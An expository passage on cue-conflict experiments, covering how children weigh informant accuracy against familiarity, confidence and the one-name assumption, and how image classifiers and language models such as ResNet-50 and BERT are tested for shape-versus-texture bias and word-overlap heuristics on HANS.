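In the *conflicting-sources design*, a child watches two people, called informants, who differ in some way. For example, one may have named familiar objects correctly and the other incorrectly, or one may be a familiar teacher and the other a stranger. The informants then disagree about something the child doesn't know, such as the name of an unusual gadget. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2021), in *Development of strategic social information seeking*, distinguish two questions that experimenters use: *ask* questions, where the child chooses whom to consult before the informants answer, and *endorse* questions, where the child chooses between their answers.

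The simplest version uses informants who differ in only one respect, which can show whether children use that cue at all. In one test, two strangers each named three familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. Four-year-olds later preferred the accurate stranger, but three-year-olds showed no preference. A second team then kept each informant in the same place, repeated what the two had said and added a fourth object. With these changes, three-year-olds also preferred the accurate informant, so their earlier failure was not due to an inability to use accuracy.

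To find out how much accuracy counts when something else favours the other informant, the tester needs informants who differ in two respects. Blakey and colleagues cite meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, that treated one-cue and two-cue tests separately. When the informants differed only in how knowledgeable they were, children favoured the more knowledgeable one, and four-year-olds did so more than three-year-olds. When the knowledgeable informant also had a social disadvantage, such as a foreign accent, children aged four to six still tended to believe her, while three-year-olds gave the two cues about equal weight.

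Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, ran both kinds of test on the same children. Their first experiment had 20 three-year-olds and 21 four-year-olds, and a second added five-year-olds, bringing the total to 61 children. The informants were two preschool teachers from different sites, and each child knew one of them.

1. **Familiarity alone.** On film, the teachers gave different names or uses for eight odd objects, such as a toilet flapper. The children chose whom to ask and whose answer to accept.
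2. **Accuracy.** The teachers named a spoon, a bottle, a brush and a doll. One was right every time and the other wrong every time, for example calling the spoon a duck. The familiar teacher was the accurate one for half the children and the inaccurate one for the other half.
3. **Both cues.** The teachers gave different names for four more odd objects, and the children chose between them again.

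In the third stage, children who had seen the familiar teacher get everything right faced agreement cases, since familiarity and accuracy favoured the same person. The other children faced conflict cases. Children of all three ages had initially preferred the familiar teacher, and the researchers looked at how that preference changed.

| Age | Familiar teacher had been accurate | Familiar teacher had been inaccurate |
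|---|---|---|
| 3 | little change | little change |
| 4 | stronger preference for her | no preference for either teacher |
| 5 | stronger preference for her | preference undermined more than at age 4 |

Because the first stage measured the effect of familiarity separately, we can see that accuracy changed the older children's choices. The four-year-olds' lack of preference in the conflict condition is harder to interpret because, as with the distance problems on the balance scale, we can't tell from the group average whether each child was torn between the teachers or some followed familiarity and others accuracy.

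In a similar study, Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) set accuracy against a native accent and proposed that children rely increasingly on past reliability during the preschool years. However, accuracy can itself be a proxy for knowledge. An informant who gets every answer from a helper is accurate without knowing the answers. *When Being Right Is Not Enough* describes a test with two equally accurate informants, one of whom always had help. Four- and five-year-olds, but not three-year-olds, preferred to ask the one who had answered unaided, so the older children were evidently considering more than accuracy.

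A child who chooses one informant over another may still accept what the rejected informant says in other circumstances. Across three experiments with 182 three- and four-year-olds, *In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants* found that children accepted what an inaccurate informant said when nobody contradicted her.

The trend towards accuracy does not hold in every version of the test. Guerrero, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues (2020), in *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?*, gave 114 schoolchildren and 57 university students science questions with two answers, one from their own teacher and one from the internet. After two questions, one source made an obvious mistake about a familiar fact, such as the name for the sound dogs make. The mistake did not reduce trust in that source at any age, and ten-year-olds were more likely to choose the source that had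 just been wrong.

One silly answer may be too little to outweigh years of experience with a teacher, or the participants may have excused it as a joke. They may also have ignored the sources and picked whichever answer sounded better. The individual answers fit this last explanation, because only 20 of the 57 seven-year-olds chose the same source on both of the first two questions, and about 28 would have done so by choosing at random.

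### A speaker's record against the one-name assumption

The second cue can be an assumption that the child brings to the test, rather than something about the informant. One such assumption is *mutual exclusivity*, the assumption that each object has only one name. A child who assumes this and sees a cup beside an unknown gadget will take a new word to mean the gadget.

Banerjee and Gangopadhyay (2026), in *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity*, put this assumption in conflict with a speaker's record of accuracy. They tested 24 English-speaking children aged four to seven in two sessions at least a week apart. Each session began with a video of two women naming six familiar objects. One was always right and the other was always wrong, for example calling a house a dog. When asked which woman had given the right names and which had given the wrong ones, all 24 children answered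 correctly.

The children then saw a novel object beside a familiar one, such as a ball or a butterfly. One of the women said a new word, such as "dep", while one of the objects bounced to show which she meant. In one session the novel object bounced, and in the other the familiar one did. Each woman used a different new word for the same object. Less than 30 seconds after the teaching ended, the child heard a third woman ask for "the dep" and pressed a button to choose between two pictures.

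The table gives the share of trials on which children chose the object that the speaker had named. Guessing would give 50%.

| Speaker's record | Object she named | Does mutual exclusivity support her? | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | novel | yes | 61% |
| Inaccurate | novel | yes | 71% |
| Accurate | familiar | no | 47% |
| Inaccurate | familiar | no | 58% |

The speaker's record and mutual exclusivity conflict in the second and third rows. Whether or not the speaker had a good record, children reliably scored above chance when she had named the novel object, but not when she had given a familiar object a new name.

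Perhaps some children believed the speaker while others followed mutual exclusivity and attached the word to the novel object beside the one she meant. Banerjee and Gangopadhyay tested this by asking for the same words with two novel objects on the screen. Children chose the object predicted by mutual exclusivity 47% of the time for the accurate speaker's words and 48% for the inaccurate speaker's. If the children had split this way and remembered their choices, they should have scored above 50% on both tests. The results look more like a failure to learn the words than a preference for either cue.

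An earlier study had a different result. Two-year-olds accepted a second name for a familiar object from an accurate speaker but were less willing to accept one from an inaccurate speaker. But the experimenters tested the children's choice immediately, and each child heard only one kind of speaker.

The new study is too small to show that a speaker's record makes no difference. With 24 children, it was likely to detect only medium or larger effects. Its supposedly harmonious condition also contained some conflict, because the two women gave the same novel object different names, and a child who assumes one name per object should resist the second. Banerjee and Gangopadhyay add that the bouncing may have been a weak sign of what the speaker meant. A conflict case can fail because neither cue is strong enough for the child to learn from, and the tester should not treat that failure as evidence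 that the child weighs the two cues equally.

### Does the same child choose the same way twice?

Most of these results are averages over a group. To draw a conclusion about one child, we need to know whether that child would choose the same way again.

In *Individual Differences in Children's Preference to Learn From a Confident Informant*, Juteau, Cossette and colleagues (2019) gave 48 four- and five-year-olds the same test twice, usually about a week apart. On each of four trials, two women on video disagreed about something, such as whether a bird lived in Asia or Africa. One spoke confidently, sitting upright with a finger raised, while the other shrugged and looked puzzled. Children got a point each time they sided with the confident woman.

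The group's average score was consistent across visits, at 2.35 out of 4 on the first and 2.50 on the second, both above the 2 expected from guessing. Individual children were much less consistent. The correlation between their scores on the two visits was 0.41 (95% credible interval 0.15 to 0.63).

Even 0.41 may overstate the test's reliability, because a child who remembered an answer or liked one woman's face would tend to repeat their choices. In a second study, 50 children aged three to five took two versions with different women and questions, one right after the other. The correlation was 0.24, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.49.

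Juteau and colleagues offer three explanations. A child's preference may really change from one occasion to the next, the test may measure a stable preference badly, or children may hardly differ in this preference. The spread of the scores is compatible with the third explanation. If every child had the same 60% chance of choosing the confident woman on each trial, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.98 points, and the actual standard deviations were 1.12 and 1.03. But luck alone would not produce a correlation between visits, so the children probably differed in some stable way, whether in their response to confidence or in something else.

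Random inconsistency in individual children does limited harm to group results because it tends to cancel out in an average, and the average preference for the confident woman appeared in both studies. However, "children prefer a confident informant" here means that they sided with her on about six trials in ten, which doesn't establish that six children in ten use confidence as their criterion.

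Claims about one child are much less secure. A child who chooses by coin toss on each of four trials has a 31% chance of siding with the confident woman at least three times. Low consistency also makes it hard to relate the score to other abilities, such as understanding what other people think. If the test's reliability is 0.24, we should not expect its scores to correlate above about 0.49 (the square root of the reliability) with even a perfect measure of anything else.

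Defenders of the design can reply that psychologists built it to compare groups, as Juteau and colleagues acknowledge. They can also cite Corriveau and Harris (2009), *Preschoolers continue to trust a more accurate informant*, which found that three- and four-year-olds as a group still favoured the accurate informant a week after seeing the evidence. This supports the group result, but individual children's preferences could change while the group average stays the same.

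A better reply is to lengthen the test. If a test has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a version *k* times as long:

new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A four-trial test with a reliability of 0.41 would need about 23 trials to reach 0.8, a common standard for measuring individuals, and one with a reliability of 0.24 would need about 50. These estimates assume that the new trials are as good as the old ones and that the child's preference stays the same throughout. Few preschoolers would stay attentive through 50 such trials, so a tester would probably have to spread them over several visits. If children's preferences really do change from day to day, they have no fixed criterion for more trials to reveal.

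### Making the conflict fair

New objects and words reduce the influence of what a child already knows, which helps when the tester wants to compare shape with size. Familiar materials are necessary when that knowledge is one of the cues, as in the mutual exclusivity test. Children can also apply what they know to invented words. In one study, they sided with a previously inaccurate informant over an accurate one about the plurals and past tenses of made-up words. Corriveau, Pickard and Harris (2011) suggest that this was because the inaccurate informant's forms were regular, such as "cras" as the plural of "cra". The test was meant to be about the speakers, but one speaker's answers sounded more like English. A tester can check for this problem by asking other children to choose between the answers without knowing who gave them.

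The two cues should also be about equally easy to notice. In *Children's reliance on the non-verbal cues of a robot versus a human*, by Verhagen, van den Berghe and colleagues (2019), a speaker pointed at a picture of a familiar object, such as a car, while asking 60 Dutch children, aged about five on average, to tap "the modi". In other trials the speaker pointed at a novel object while asking for the car. The children generally followed the pointing rather than the word, whether the speaker was a person or a robot. But pointing is much more conspicuous than a glance, and earlier studies found it a much stronger cue in this kind of test. A tester who used only pointing could easily overestimate how much children favor a speaker's gestures over her words.

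Differences in shape and colour can't be measured in a common unit, which is also a problem in tests of image models. One solution is to test each cue alone first. Suppose children can pick out the odd object 95% of the time when it differs in shape but only 70% of the time when it differs in colour. The tester should make the colours more distinct until the two percentages are close, and only then put shape and colour in conflict. Another solution is to exaggerate the difference in the cue that children don't follow. The dax test did this with a hundredfold change in size, which no child could have failed to notice.

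Cues that are equally noticeable can still differ in how much evidence they provide. Corriveau and Harris set four naming errors against a child's whole acquaintance with a teacher, while Guerrero and colleagues used a single error. Each result shows how children weigh a particular number of errors against a particular degree of familiarity, not whether they value accuracy above familiarity in general. Varying the number of errors would show how many it takes to change a child's mind.

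Counterbalancing keeps accidental cues from lining up with the ones under test. As on the balance scale, the tester swaps left and right for half the trials or half the children, and does the same with the order of speaking, the pairing of words with objects and the person who plays each role. Corriveau and Harris counterbalanced familiarity by recruiting children from two preschools and using a teacher from each, so each teacher was familiar to one group and a stranger to the other. A preference for the familiar teacher across both groups could not come from one woman looking kinder.

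Adults in the room can also give accidental cues, as they did for Clever Hans. Yee and colleagues told parents not to hint at the answer, filmed them to make sure, and discarded the data of three children whose parents did not comply.

Finally, the tester has to check that the child noticed both cues and still remembers them. Corriveau and Harris used two checks. After each naming clip, they asked the child what the object was really called, and every three- and four-year-old in the first experiment answered correctly all four times. This showed that the children could recognize a spoon, but not that they remembered which teacher had called it a duck. The researchers therefore also asked, both before and after the final trials, whether each teacher had been good at answering and which had been better. Guerrero and colleagues used only the first kind of check, so some of their participants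 may have noticed the wrong answer without noticing which source gave it.

The timing of the check also matters. Banerjee and Gangopadhyay asked about the two women before the teaching stage, and all the children passed. The children then sat through 16 teaching trials before the test and could have forgotten who was reliable. Asking again at the end would have shown whether they had.

A tester should decide beforehand whether to exclude children who fail a check. Excluding them shows which cue children follow when they know both, while including them shows what children of that age typically do. If many three-year-olds but few five-year-olds fail, a large age difference may appear only when those children are included. That difference would be due to memory rather than a change of criterion.

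## Building conflict cases for image and text models

An experimenter can set shape against material for a child by making a U out of sponge. This is harder with an image classifier, a network that assigns pictures to categories. The classifier can use only the categories it learned from photographs, and nearly every photographed cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat. The tester therefore has to make pictures that combine the outline of one category with the surface of another.

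In 2018, some researchers thought convolutional networks recognise objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, while others thought they rely mostly on texture, the repeating pattern of a surface. Networks could still classify pictures whose overall shape had been scrambled, and they did badly on sketches. Both findings supported the texture view, but a network trained on photographs might do badly on sketches simply because its training data contained none.

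### A cat with the skin of an elephant

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) made its conflict cases by *style transfer*, which repaints one picture in the style of another. The method runs both pictures through a trained network. It keeps the network's responses to the first picture, which record what is where. For the second picture, it keeps only the correlations between responses across the whole image, which record which small features occur together but not their positions. The method then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until it matches the first picture's layout and the second picture's correlations.

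The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bicycle and oven. They also collected 48 textures, three per category. An animal's texture was usually a patch of skin or fur, while a bottle's texture was a picture of many bottles together. They kept only pictures that all four networks being tested classified correctly. They then made five hybrid images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, leaving 1,200 conflict cases.

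Ten people saw each hybrid for a fraction of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were asked which object they saw and told that no answer was right or wrong. The four networks classified the same hybrids. All four had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The percentages below leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

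| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

ResNet-50 classified an image of a tabby cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with 64% probability, and none of its top three labels was a kind of cat.

Two further groups of ten people saw the same hybrids with different instructions. People told to ignore the texture answered almost exactly as the first group had, and people told to ignore the shape still often answered according to shape. The human preference for shape was therefore not just a result of how people interpreted a vague question.

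Geirhos and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which each photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The retrained network chose the shape 81% of the time, up from 22%. They used one style-transfer program for the training pictures and another for the test, so the increase is unlikely to come from familiarity with one program's quirks.

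The four networks date from 2012 to 2015, and the percentages describe models of that generation. Other researchers have used the hybrids to test newer models ever since.

### What the shape score leaves out

The usual summary of this test is the *shape-bias score*:

shape-bias score = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

Suppose two models classify 200 hybrids.

| | Shape | Texture | Other | Score | Shape choices out of 200 |
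|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% | 30% |
| Model B | 120 | 80 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

Model B recognises twice as many shapes and twice as many textures as Model A, but both models have the same score. The score can also rise without any improvement. If Model B got worse at textures, so that 40 of its 80 texture answers became "other", its score would rise to 75%.

Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture are common. Geirhos and colleagues noted that both people and networks seemed to find a substantial fraction of the hybrid images hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a range of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks with answers limited to the test's own categories. On average, the networks named the shape 20% of the time and the texture 30%, so half of their answers matched neither.

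Limiting the answers also affects the score. If a network's first guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", it gets credit for "cat" when "rabbit" is not on the list of permitted answers. When Kim and colleagues accepted only the networks' first choices, the averages fell to 4% for shape and 21% for texture. A score calculated from the averages drops from 40% to 16%, although the networks and pictures are the same. A tester should therefore report all three counts and the list of permitted answers along with the score.

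### Objections to the hybrids

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the test's design pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. They make three objections to it.

The first problem is that the texture images contain shapes. A "chair texture" is an image of many chairs, so a boat painted with it is covered in parts of chairs, and a network that answers "chair" may be recognising those parts. The textures also contain colour, which the choice between shape and texture does not account for.

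Their second objection is that style transfer covers the whole picture with the texture, while the shape occupies only part of it. A convolutional network pools evidence from all over the picture, so the texture can contribute from more places. Geirhos and colleagues ran a control experiment that supports this objection. They filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, and the networks' preference for texture weakened. However, they warn that shape and texture are harder to tell apart in those pictures, so the background may not account for the whole change.

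The third objection is that the response icons showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged people to match outlines. In their own experiment, Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with written names, but they included no hybrids, so they could not measure the icons' effect. The icons probably don't explain a figure as high as 95.9%. Young children also tend to extend names by shape when they choose among real objects.

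### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues proposed cue suppression as an alternative to conflict. It measures *reliance*, meaning how much performance falls when a cue is removed or weakened. They took 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

- To suppress overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid of tiles and shuffled them.
- To suppress local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
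- To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
- To suppress colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. The table shows how much accuracy each group or model kept, relative to its accuracy on the original photographs. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions, and ConvNeXtV2 and EfficientNet are newer convolutional networks.

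| | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Suppressing local shape reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy far more than suppressing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept without local shape, so the architecture alone cannot explain that weakness.

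The comparison between 28% and 80% for ResNet-50 is uneven because the shuffle removed more of the shape than the smoothing filter removed of the texture. By the researchers' measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture in a sample of photographs, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger blur would have removed more texture, but it would also have damaged the shapes.

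Shuffling also creates false edges where tiles meet, and these might lower a network's accuracy even if it could classify images without local shape. People coped fairly well with the same edges, but they may be better at ignoring them. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They add that some modern training methods cut patches out of pictures, which may prepare a network for shuffled tiles in particular.

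The scoring rule makes less difference. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the model gave the right category a probability above 50%. When they required only that the right category have the highest probability, the two figures for ResNet-50 rose to 36% and 84%.

Reliance also depends on the task. With all 1,000 ImageNet categories instead of 16, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy when the filter suppressed texture and 24% when shuffling suppressed local shape. Texture presumably matters more for telling dog breeds apart than for telling a dog from a truck. Suppressing texture reduced accuracy much more in networks trained on aerial and satellite images than in networks trained on everyday photographs, and most of those trained on medical images depended heavily on colour.

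### Two replies

*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, ICML 2026) defended the texture-bias claim with much simpler pictures. Each training picture was 28 pixels square and contained either a striped square or a dotted circle, at a random size and position, so a network could learn the training set from shape alone or texture alone. Kayyam then tested the network on four kinds of picture: the original combinations, the swapped combinations (dotted squares and striped circles), texture without shape, and shape without texture. In the swapped pictures, which put the two criteria in conflict, the texture stayed inside the object, which removes the objection about backgrounds.

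All the networks did almost perfectly on the original combinations. On the reversed ones they followed the texture, and they also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The conflict and suppression tests therefore agreed. The position paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that much of the evidence for shape bias comes from sensitivity to local fragments of contour rather than to the whole object. If so, Burgert and colleagues could be right about local shape even if networks rely more on texture than on global shape.

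Kayyam's explanation of the bias is less convincing than the result. He attributes the bias to convolution, whose small filters favour local patterns. But his comparison included a network without convolution or any other built-in spatial structure, and it too did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Stripes and dots may just have been easier to tell apart at that size than squares and circles. Retraining also changed ResNet-50's behaviour a great deal in both Geirhos's and Burgert's experiments. Kayyam replies that such training changes what a network does but leaves the underlying mechanism intact, so the bias returns when the pictures change.

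Kim and colleagues created new pictures and a new score. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. They used 300 photographs per category to make 6,000 pictures, each showing only one cue. Networks could output any category they were trained to recognise.

Their score is based on where the correct category ranks in a network's full list of guesses. First place earns 1 point, second place 1/2, and hundredth place 1/100. A network that ranks the correct category first, second and fourth on three shape pictures has a shape sensitivity of (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58. Texture sensitivity is calculated the same way, and the relative preference for texture is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

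By this measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the old hybrids. Reporting the two sensitivities separately also reveals changes that the old score hides. When Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of networks' internal numbers from 32 bits down to 2, the networks' ordinary accuracy fell and their shape-bias score on the hybrids rose, but their sensitivity to both cues fell on the new pictures.

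However, the new pictures do not put shape and texture in conflict. They test how well a network recognises each cue alone, not which one it follows when the two disagree, so the figure of 0.49 is not a preference in the sense psychologists use in studies of children. The shape and texture pictures also come from different categories, and a network may find brain coral easier to recognise than an hourglass for reasons unrelated to texture in general.

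Kim and colleagues support their test partly by showing that it detects more shape preference after training that should encourage such a preference. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on their being right about what each kind of training encourages.

### How preference and reliance can differ

Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each category and answers with the highest total. In a photograph of a cat, the shape contributes 4 points to "cat" and the fur contributes 5. The highest-scoring wrong category has 2 points. If we remove the fur, "cat" still wins by 4 to 2, and if we remove the shape, it wins by 5 to 2. A suppression test would therefore show no reliance on either cue, since either is enough on its own. But if we give the cat elephant skin, "elephant" wins by 5 to 4. With these scores, the network follows texture whenever the two cues conflict, even though it can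 still recognize the cat when texture is removed.

This example does not explain the ordinary ResNet-50. It preferred texture in the hybrids, but suppressing local shape harmed it more than suppressing texture did. If texture always supplied more evidence than shape, removing shape would leave the stronger cue in place and could not do more harm than removing texture. So either the strength of the cues differed between the two experiments, or the experimenters removed one cue more thoroughly than the other.

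Here is how different strengths could produce the result. The best wrong category again has 2 points in every picture.

| Picture | Shape | Texture | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 4 for cat | 1 for cat | cat |
| Texture removed | 4 for cat | none | cat |
| Shape removed | none | 1 for cat | wrong category |
| Cat shape, elephant skin | 3 for cat | 5 for elephant | elephant |

This network relies mostly on shape to classify ordinary photographs. In the hybrid, the elephant skin fills the background and partly obscures the cat, so texture becomes the stronger cue. A suppression test would show that the network relies on shape, while a conflict test would show that it prefers texture in the hybrids, and both results would be correct.

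Burgert and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the apparent texture choices were partly responses to local shapes inside the textures. The uneven suppression of texture and shape could also have contributed. The published results do not show how much each factor mattered.

Which measurement to use depends on the images the classifier will see. If the camera may go out of focus, the engineer should measure how much accuracy falls when fine detail disappears. If the images may include toy animals made of patterned cloth, the engineer needs to know whether the classifier follows shape or texture when the two conflict.

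### Sentences that share their words

Text gives a tester more control than images do, because reordering a few words can change the right answer without affecting the proxy. In *natural language inference*, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be too. A simple proxy is word overlap, where the model answers "entailed" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise.

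McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to separate this proxy from entailment. They illustrate the idea with this pair:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Word overlap | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | entailed | entailed |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | entailed | not entailed |

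The two premises contain the same words. A model that ignores word order has to give both items the same answer, so it will get one right and one wrong. The first item is an agreement case and the second is a conflict case.

The researchers had good reason to suspect that models use word overlap as a proxy for entailment. MNLI, a standard training collection, has 392,702 sentence pairs. In 2,419 of them, all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, and "entailed" is correct for 2,158 of those, or 89%. Only 261 pairs contradict the overlap rule, about one in 1,500 of the whole collection. Even these are weak evidence against it, because 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could learn a special rule for negation and still use overlap everywhere else.

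HANS tests three versions of the proxy, each narrower than the last. The broadest is word overlap in any order. Under the *subsequence* rule, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" wrongly entails "The actor danced". Under the *constituent* rule, it entails only its complete grammatical units, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" wrongly entails "The artist slept". For each version, HANS has five sentence templates in which the proxy gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. Each template has 1,000 items, for a total of 30,000.

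They also guarded against other explanations for a right or wrong answer. They left out pairs such as "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", because a model could reject the second sentence as implausible without comparing it with the first. For templates that depend on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction, so that a model would not fail because the usage was new to it.

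McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI. The best was BERT, a language model from 2018, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test.

| Version of the proxy | BERT, entailed items | BERT, items not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The separate columns show that BERT answered "entailed" almost every time. The average of the six figures hides this pattern because, at 55%, it looks like guessing between two answers. BERT made some exceptions, correctly rejecting entailment on about half of the items with a clause introduced by a word such as "if" or "unless", but on none of those that swapped subject and object.

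The items were also hard for people. Three linguists averaged 97%, but 95 online workers averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded another 105 for getting simple control questions wrong. The 95 workers did about equally well on the entailed items (75%) and the non-entailed items (77%), so their mistakes probably did not come from relying on word overlap.

BERT was capable of learning the distinction. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new items from the same templates to its training, and it then scored almost 100% on every part of HANS. But when they left entailed passive sentences out of the added items and kept the passives that were not entailed, BERT got every entailed passive wrong. It had probably learned that a passive premise means "not entailed", which is another proxy. (BERT could already tell subjects from objects in other tasks, but a model can hold information without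 using it, a matter for the next section.)

These results are from 2019, but BERT still fails HANS after ordinary training. In *UNMASK* (2026), it scored 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three kinds of conflict case, averaged over three training runs. Of the methods that reduced the bias without losing accuracy on entailed items, the best raised these scores to 55%, 19% and 35%, and overall accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. Another method improved accuracy on the conflict cases but lowered it to 72% on the entailed items. A tester who scored only the conflict cases could mistake a greater readiness to answer "not entailed" for better understanding.

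*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses HANS to test whether a seven-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2, trained on MNLI, has the same weakness as BERT. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), some models received only graphs of the sentences' meanings, which represent who did what to whom. The paper's error analysis suggests that such a model could learn to rely on shared symbols in the graphs, just as BERT relied on shared words.

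We should not extend these results to the largest models of 2026, which can answer such questions without training on MNLI. HANS would also be a questionable test of those models, because its items and templates have been public since 2019 and a high score might only mean that a model saw them in training. A tester would do better to write new templates and report agreement and conflict cases separately.

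### Checking a constructed case

As in the tests with children, each cue should be recognisable alone. Geirhos and colleagues ensured this for their source pictures, but mixing can make a cue unrecognisable. Kim and colleagues describe a bear shape that disappears under a texture of clocks. They asked people to identify the shape or the texture in the old hybrids. Agreement between the answers was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The tester should therefore check the finished pictures too, and analyse separately those in which both cues remain clear.

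The check has to cover the model as well as people. On HANS, that means confirming that the model has learned the vocabulary and grammatical constructions. A high score on the agreement cases does not confirm this, because a model that always answers "entailed" gets them all right.

The tester should also make sure that nothing else has changed. The passive sentences about the judge and the actor meet this requirement because they have the same words and length. Pictures are harder to control. Shuffling tiles, for example, creates false edges, so the tester could draw lines along the tile borders of an unshuffled picture. If accuracy falls there too, false edges explain part of the effect. For hybrids, the tester could vary how much of the background the texture covers and see whether the preference changes.

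Researchers should report results for each combination of cues, since a few strong textures can dominate an average. Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, tested two macaques on the pictures from Geirhos and colleagues. The monkeys were right 80% to 89% of the time when shape and texture agreed. Accuracy dropped to 14% for elephant shapes with chair textures. But the effect of a conflicting texture varied widely between combinations, so neither a general preference for texture nor one for shape would summarize the results well.

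Finally, a constructed case can be so strange that a model's response to it is weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary inputs. No photograph shows a cat with elephant skin, and a network has to output some label even if the picture resembles nothing it has learned. Some HANS sentences are also odd, such as "The senators paid in the office danced", which is grammatical but easy to misread. Making the cases in two different ways helps, because a preference that appears in both style-transfer hybrids and textured silhouettes is less likely to be an artifact of either method.

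The tester can also look for conflict cases that already exist. The 261 pairs in MNLI that contradict word overlap include ordinary sentences from published writing. The tester can collect similar pairs from outside the training set, but has to exclude any that another proxy, such as negation, would solve. If a model handles the remaining natural cases but fails the constructed ones, the construction may be at fault.

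## Training on ambiguous data and testing on separated data

When ResNet-50 labels a cat-shaped picture "elephant", the cause may be the network or the million photographs it was trained on. Nobody knows exactly how well shape and texture predict the category in those photographs. An experimenter who builds both the training set and the test set can distinguish between the two explanations.

In this design, the learner trains only on cases where the two criteria agree and is then tested on cases where they conflict. The training data fit both criteria, so they cannot explain why the learner follows one and not the other. The explanation must be a tendency in the learner itself, which machine-learning researchers call an *inductive bias*. Repeating the experiment with many learners of the same kind shows which criterion that kind tends to acquire.

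### Which "is" moves to the front?

English speakers turn "The boy is happy" into "Is the boy happy?" by moving the auxiliary verb to the front. A child who has heard many such pairs might have learned to move either the first auxiliary in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules produce the same question from a simple sentence, but they produce different questions from "The boy who is watching is happy".

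| Rule | Resulting question |
|---|---|
| Move the main auxiliary | Is the boy who is watching happy? |
| Move the first auxiliary | Is the boy who watching is happy? |

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions like these, yet everyone who learns English ends up with the main-auxiliary rule. He concluded that children innately favor rules based on sentence structure over rules based on word order.

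Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested this claim by prompting thirty children aged three to five to ask yes/no questions. A second experiment examined the errors the children made, and a third tested whether children generalise from the meanings of noun phrases instead of from structure. Crain and Nakayama concluded that children "unerringly" adopt structure-dependent rules and that these rules do not depend on what the noun phrases mean.

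"Unerringly" describes the kind of rule children use, not how accurate their questions are. Earlier work cited in *Teaching the unlearnable* (Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery, 2020) found that children aged six to seven get only about 65% of such questions right. One mistake is to repeat an auxiliary, as in "Is the crocodile who's hot is eating?" A child could make this mistake by copying either auxiliary to the front and leaving the original in place. Both auxiliaries are "is", so the error is not evidence for either rule. With a sentence such as "The boy who can swim is happy", the first word of the question would show which auxiliary the child had copied.

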